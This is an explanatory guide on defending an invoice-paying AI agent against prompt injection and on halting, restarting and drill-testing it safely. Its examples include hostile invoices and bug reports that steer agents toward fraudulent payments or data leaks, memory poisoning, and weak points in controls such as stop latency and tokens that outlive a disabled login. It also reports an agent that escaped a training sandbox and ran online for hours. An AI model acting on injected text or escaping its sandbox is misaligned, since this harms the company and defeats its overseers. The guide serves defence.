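Suppose a fraudster phoned the company last week, posed as a supplier and persuaded an employee to change the supplier's account number in the finance system. Today the harness releases the payment because the number is correctly labelled as coming from that system, even though the number itself is wrong.

Labels can help if an agent made the change. In the model that Costa and colleagues describe, data that a tool writes to a store keeps the joined label of everything that went into it. An account number copied from an email would still be labeled untrusted when another run read it a week later. This works only if the finance system stores the labels and every program that writes to it supplies them. If an employee retypes a number from a forged letter, the label won't show that the number came from the letter.

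Systems that infer trust from where data is stored are especially vulnerable to mislabeling. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version of GitHub's server for agents that labels content from private code repositories as trusted. If an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server would label the stranger's text as trusted.

Who wrote a record can be better evidence of whether to trust it than where it is stored. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks CaMeL's programs before they run, allows for data that is trusted only under certain conditions. For example, a calendar event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it but not if someone else did. *CaMeLoT* treats the description as tainted until it is known who wrote it.

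The finance department could similarly record who entered each account number and how they confirmed it. The harness would treat a changed account number as untrusted until a second employee had called the supplier on a phone number already on file. This would probably have exposed last week's fraud. However, no label derived from employees' entries could catch two employees working together.

### Content saved to memory

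An agent writes to its own memory. An invoice might lead the model to save a note that a supplier is allowed to use a new account. A month later, the company's own memory tool returns the note without the invoice. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attack could survive a reset by being saved in memory.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists both memory updates and privileged tool calls among the things untrusted data should not influence without authorisation. Under the storage rule from Costa and colleagues, the note would keep the invoice's untrusted label. A harness that can't store labels should treat everything in memory as untrusted.

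Memory shared between users can also let information pass between people whom the system should keep apart. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes this problem in a case study of OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants. FORGE blocked these leaks with fixed rules about identity and approval, along with rules that depend on the meaning of the content. Only the fixed rules could support a hard stop.

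### Labels in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit developers already use to build agents, now includes FIDES as an optional, experimental feature. In the announcement's sample attack, which closely resembles the line about the finance director, an attacker writes in a public bug report that the user has already authorised access to secret files, and asks the agent to post their contents. This may lead the model to read a file, but the framework blocks it from posting private data in public.

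If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted by default, so rules about untrusted data would not apply to invoices from an unlabelled mailbox. This default fails open, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change it. Microsoft is also considering letting labels expire when an agent condenses its context. That could be dangerous, because a summary can repeat an invoice's claims after the invoice itself is no longer in the context.

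GitHub's server can now attach labels to the results it returns, if the operator switches the feature on. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has experimental support for enforcing policies based on those labels, but Microsoft says this support covers only selected tools from that server.

An accounts department could try the Agent Framework today, but would have to adapt it. A developer can mark a tool to refuse untrusted inputs, either by blocking the call or by asking a person to approve it. A payment tool marked this way would refuse every invoice, because the amount always comes from a supplier. The company would still need its own check on the account number, and code to end the run when that check failed.

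## Halting safely, restarting, and the cost of false stops

Ending a run stops the agent from making more tool calls, but it doesn't reverse the calls the harness has already carried out. Some of them may still be taking effect at a bank or in another company's software. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens to unfinished work, who may restart the agent, and how many legitimate runs it is willing to interrupt.

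### Work that continues after a halt

Suppose the agent has read six invoices and is paying them in a single run. The bank has settled the first two payments. The harness has sent the third, for 4,000 euros, but the bank has not confirmed it. The fourth invoice is the one for 48,000 euros, and the harness halts when the model proposes to pay it. The model has not yet proposed paying the last two.

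The halt does not affect the first three payments. To recover a settled payment, the company would have to ask the recipient or the bank to return it. The company may still be able to withdraw the third payment if the bank has only queued it, but somebody has to request that separately. Losing track of the third payment would be worse, because on its next run the agent might see the invoice listed as unpaid in the company's records and pay it again.

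Jobs that an agent hands to other services can also keep running after it stops. According to Omni's developer page *Cancel AI job*, the service cancels a queued job immediately, lets a running job finish its current iteration, and cannot cancel a job that is already delivering its results. According to Galtea's *Cancel a job*, a running job stops at its next checkpoint, and whatever it has already created remains. Neither page covers payments, but a company needs the same facts from its bank, including how late it can cancel a payment and how it learns whether the cancellation worked.

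An agent may also have started other agents. If the accounts-payable agent had asked a second agent to email suppliers about missing order numbers, the second agent would run in its own loop and keep sending emails after the first agent halts. The harness should give every agent working on a task the same task identifier, so that one halt can end all their loops and the gateway can refuse calls from any agent that continues. Scheduled jobs have no loop to end, so the harness also needs a list of the jobs the agents created so that it can cancel them.

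### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine builders have a similar problem with moving parts. If a worker cuts the power to a heavy rotating blade, it may spin for some time, but a motor that still has power can brake it. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. The first immediately removes power from the moving parts. The second is a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then removes it. The third is a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterwards, which the standard does not allow as an emergency stop.

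For the accounts-payable agent, the closest equivalent to power is the login that lets it release payments.

| Kind of stop | What the company would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Kill the harness and disable its login at once | No program is left to find out what happened to the third payment |
| Controlled, then power off | Refuse new payments at once, complete the records, then disable the login | The login works for a few seconds longer |
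| Controlled, power left on | Pause the run and keep the login active | The model can propose payments again as soon as the run resumes, with the hostile invoice still in its context |

The company should normally choose a controlled stop that ends with the login disabled. After the fourth invoice triggers the halt, the sequence would be:

1. The harness stops calling the model, and the gateway refuses all new payments for the task.
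2. The harness asks the finance system about the third payment. If it gets no clear answer, it records the result as unknown and keeps the 4,000 euros reserved in the day's total.
3. The harness writes a notice for the clerk, with two payments settled, one unknown, one refused and two not attempted.
4. The finance system disables the agent's login, and the harness ends the run.

None of these steps relies on the model, which the invoice may still be influencing. The steps also need a deadline. For example, if the finance system has not responded within 30 seconds, a separate program should disable the login anyway and leave the clerk to check the third payment by hand. An immediate stop is better if the harness itself may be at fault, as when payments continue after it has reported a halt.

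The harness should not reverse the two settled payments. They may be legitimate, and a reversal is another transfer that could go wrong. But the clerk should examine both, because the agent had read all six invoices before it paid the first. Whoever wrote the fourth invoice could have influenced every payment in the run, even those within the limits.

If each payment request carries a unique identifier and the finance system recognises repeats, a later run can resend the request for the third payment without paying twice. The harness has to derive the identifier from the invoice, because a new random one for each attempt would make the second request look like a new payment.

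### The delay between an order and its effect

The payment limits have no delay of this kind, because each payment waits until the check is complete. By contrast, an order from outside the run, such as a clerk pressing a kill switch, arrives while the agent is working. If the agent can release $r$ payments per second, each of at most $x$ euros, and an order takes $d$ seconds to have its effect, the company can lose up to about

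$$r \times d \times x$$

in the meantime. An agent that makes a payment every five seconds could release seven in 35 seconds, or 35,000 euros at 5,000 euros each. The daily limit would keep the loss to 20,000 euros.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes an internal system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache of earlier authorisations, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), and the job's own code keeps running after its model output stops. In an accounts department, that code could still send payments the model had already proposed. A euro instant payment takes about ten seconds to arrive, so a payment freeze delayed by 35 seconds would be too late to stop one.

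Noticing that an agent has gone wrong can take far longer than carrying out the order to stop it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop of more than 400 people warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. An accounts department therefore has to rely on its limits to cap the loss until someone presses the kill switch.

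### Who may restart the agent

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a stop to remain in force until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must only allow a restart, not trigger one, so that nobody starts a saw by releasing its stop button while a colleague is still clearing the blade.

An agent's harness should separate the two actions in the same way. One person clears the halt after finding out what happened, and the agent stays idle until someone starts a new run. If clearing the halt resumed the old run, the model would continue with the 48,000-euro invoice in its context. The new run should start with an empty context and without that invoice, but keep the day's payment total.

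Three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, have published more detailed advice on recovery. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for AI, which the agencies call "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. They advise organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, to build ways to carry out those responses automatically, and to be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly.

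Under the practices summarised in the National Law Review, an organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent accessed. Before restarting, it should rebuild the system from versions it has verified and confirm that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

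The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. An accounts department would waste a lot of time if it rebuilt its system whenever the payee list was briefly offline. It could match the evidence to the cause instead:

| Cause of the halt | Who may clear it | Evidence needed |
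|---|---|---|
| A check failed or timed out | Clerk | The check gives the right answers on test payments |
| The run reached 40 tool calls | Clerk | The log shows ordinary work, such as an unusually full mailbox |
| A payment broke a limit, with no sign of hostile text | Accounts manager | Someone has found the cause and accounted for every payment in the run |
| Hostile text may have influenced the agent | Finance director and a security specialist | The text is out of the mailbox and the agent's memory; no scheduled jobs remain; the agent has new credentials; a replay ends in a halt |

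A clerk can't always tell an honest mistake from an attack, so an unexplained halt should count as a possible attack.

In the US document, a "control incident" is an agent taking significant actions without instruction from its operator "or any adversarial source". The fraud on the 48,000-euro invoice would not count, because a footnote treats the effects of prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. An unauthorised payment counts only if the agent made it unprompted.

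The company's halt should be the same whether the agent misbehaved on its own or was attacked, because nobody yet knows the cause when the payment is proposed. The distinction is still useful to researchers, and a successful injection would probably still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* also criticises the exclusion of prompt injection. Its author co-founded the security company Mitiga, which has a commercial interest in the subject. He objects that the document's list of what to monitor omits the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He advises giving each agent its own short-lived credential, as does the NCSC.

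### Stop duties in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For payments, a safe state would presumably include knowing which ones have gone out, which is a further reason to prefer a controlled stop.

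Under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. An agent that only pays invoices is probably in neither group. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a halt available.

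### A hundred false stops for each attack

A false stop is a halt of a run that was doing nothing wrong. Even an accurate detector can produce far more false stops than true ones if attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of runs under attack, $t$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of clean runs that it wrongly stops. The number of false stops for each true one is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,t}$$

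If one run in 10,000 is under attack, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly stops 1 per cent of clean runs will produce about 100 false stops for each true one. If it catches only 80 per cent of attacks, the ratio rises to about 125 to 1.

Suppose the company processes 100 invoices a day, each in its own run. The detector would stop about one legitimate invoice a day and catch one attack every 100 working days. If investigating each false stop costs 15 euros of the clerk's time, the company spends about 1,500 euros per attack caught. That could still be good value, because a fraudulent invoice for 4,900 euros might get past every payment limit.

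The arithmetic assumes that the clerk investigates the hundredth stop as carefully as the first. After months of false alarms, she may well clear stops without reading the invoices, and the detector will catch fewer attacks in practice than in testing. An operator can improve the ratio by using the detector only where attacks are more common. If one invoice in 100 from unknown senders were an attack, the same detector would produce about one false stop for each true one.

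Exact limits don't have an error rate of this sort. A payment of 4,000 euros to a listed account passes a 5,000-euro limit every time the harness checks it. When an exact limit stops an honest run, there is an identifiable reason, such as a supplier that has changed banks. The company can count such cases before deployment by running the rule on past payments. If three of last month's 2,000 payments would have triggered the payee rule, it can phone those suppliers and update the list.

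Most halts under the payee rule may involve honest suppliers, because companies probably change banks more often than fraudsters send invoices. But the clerk has a specific fact to confirm, which is easier than working out why a detector gave an email a high score. Exact rules also fail in clusters, whereas a detector's mistakes may be scattered over a month. If the payee list is down for an hour, the rule stops every payment proposed in that hour.

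The company can make false stops less disruptive without relaxing any limit. When the harness halts a run, it can put the unpaid invoice in the clerk's queue and process the others in new runs. An honest supplier then waits only for the clerk to review that invoice.

### When checks help an agent finish its work

Checks can make an agent less useful, as operators often assume. The guard that Qin and colleagues tested reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case in which checks made an agent more successful.

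The study used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores a customer-service agent by the final state of a database. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools don't enforce it. If the agent requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool carries it out and returns no error. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

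The researchers added four checks that compare a proposed change with the policy and the current records, without calling a model. If a check fails, the harness blocks the change and tells the agent why. Over 250 attempts at 50 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with 750 attempts. The share of tasks the model completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test and describe the result only as suggestive.

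In one task, which resembles the line about the finance director, a user gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In the reported tests, agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The check used the booking record, so the user's false information did not affect it.

The checks themselves varied enormously in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change.

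| Check | Changes blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was as deterministic as the others, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. A program that applies a badly written rule will make the same mistake every time, so an operator has to count false stops separately for each rule. An overall figure would have hidden the baggage check's errors because the cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

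The benefit also depended on the tools accepting forbidden changes. In retail tasks where the tools already enforced the policy, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with added checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute much of the fall to a mistake in their code that blocked corrected attempts. They also wrote the airline checks with access to the policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the results might be weaker on new ones.

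The improvement doesn't transfer directly to hard stops. The checks in the study block one change and let the agent try again, which a halt would not, and part of the benefit may come from the reason they give the agent. Even with retries, the agent failed one task in all five attempts because the same check kept blocking it. The accounts-payable policy uses both approaches, allowing one more attempt after a missing order number and none after a payment to an unlisted account.

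The researchers also let a change go ahead if a check crashed, to avoid false blocks. That is reasonable in an experiment about task success, but a hard stop has to halt the agent when a check crashes.

### Testing a stop

An operator should test the whole sequence, from the forbidden proposal to the restart, before the agent handles real money. The three US agencies recommend running regular drills and having both people and AI systems test the controls before deployment. They say AI systems should take part only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The accounts department can run its drills on a copy of the finance system, with a test bank account.

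Planting the 48,000-euro invoice in the mailbox tests the payment check only if the model attempts the payment. The tester should therefore also run a drill that replaces the model's output with a forbidden payment call, to test whether the harness blocks it. A drill for each rule in the policy would catch a check that a developer had disconnected by accident.

Another drill should disable the checks. The tester can take the payee list offline, make it respond too slowly, return an empty reply, or shut down the gateway while a payment is waiting. Each failure should end the run without a payment. The tester should then restore the failed part and confirm that the agent stays idle until someone clears the halt and, as a separate step, starts a new run.

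Some faults appear only when several agents work at once. To test for these, the tester can have two agents propose payments of 4,000 euros at the same moment, when 16,000 euros have been spent. Exactly one payment should go through. In another drill, the tester should order a stop while ten agents are working, including some started by other agents. The number of payments released after the order and the time of the last one show how long the stop actually takes, which may be longer than the developers expect.

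The tester should also measure false stops by running legitimate invoices through the system. A test with no false stops may still miss a faulty detector, because one that wrongly stops 1 per cent of legitimate runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 in a test of that size ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). For an exact limit, testing a few payments just above and below it is more informative than testing hundreds of ordinary ones.

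After every halt that should disable the agent's login, the tester should use the old credentials on another computer to try to send one cent to the test account. Disabling a login may not cancel access tokens already issued, and some stay valid until they expire. If the payment goes through, the harness has ended the run, but anyone who copied the token can still spend the company's money.
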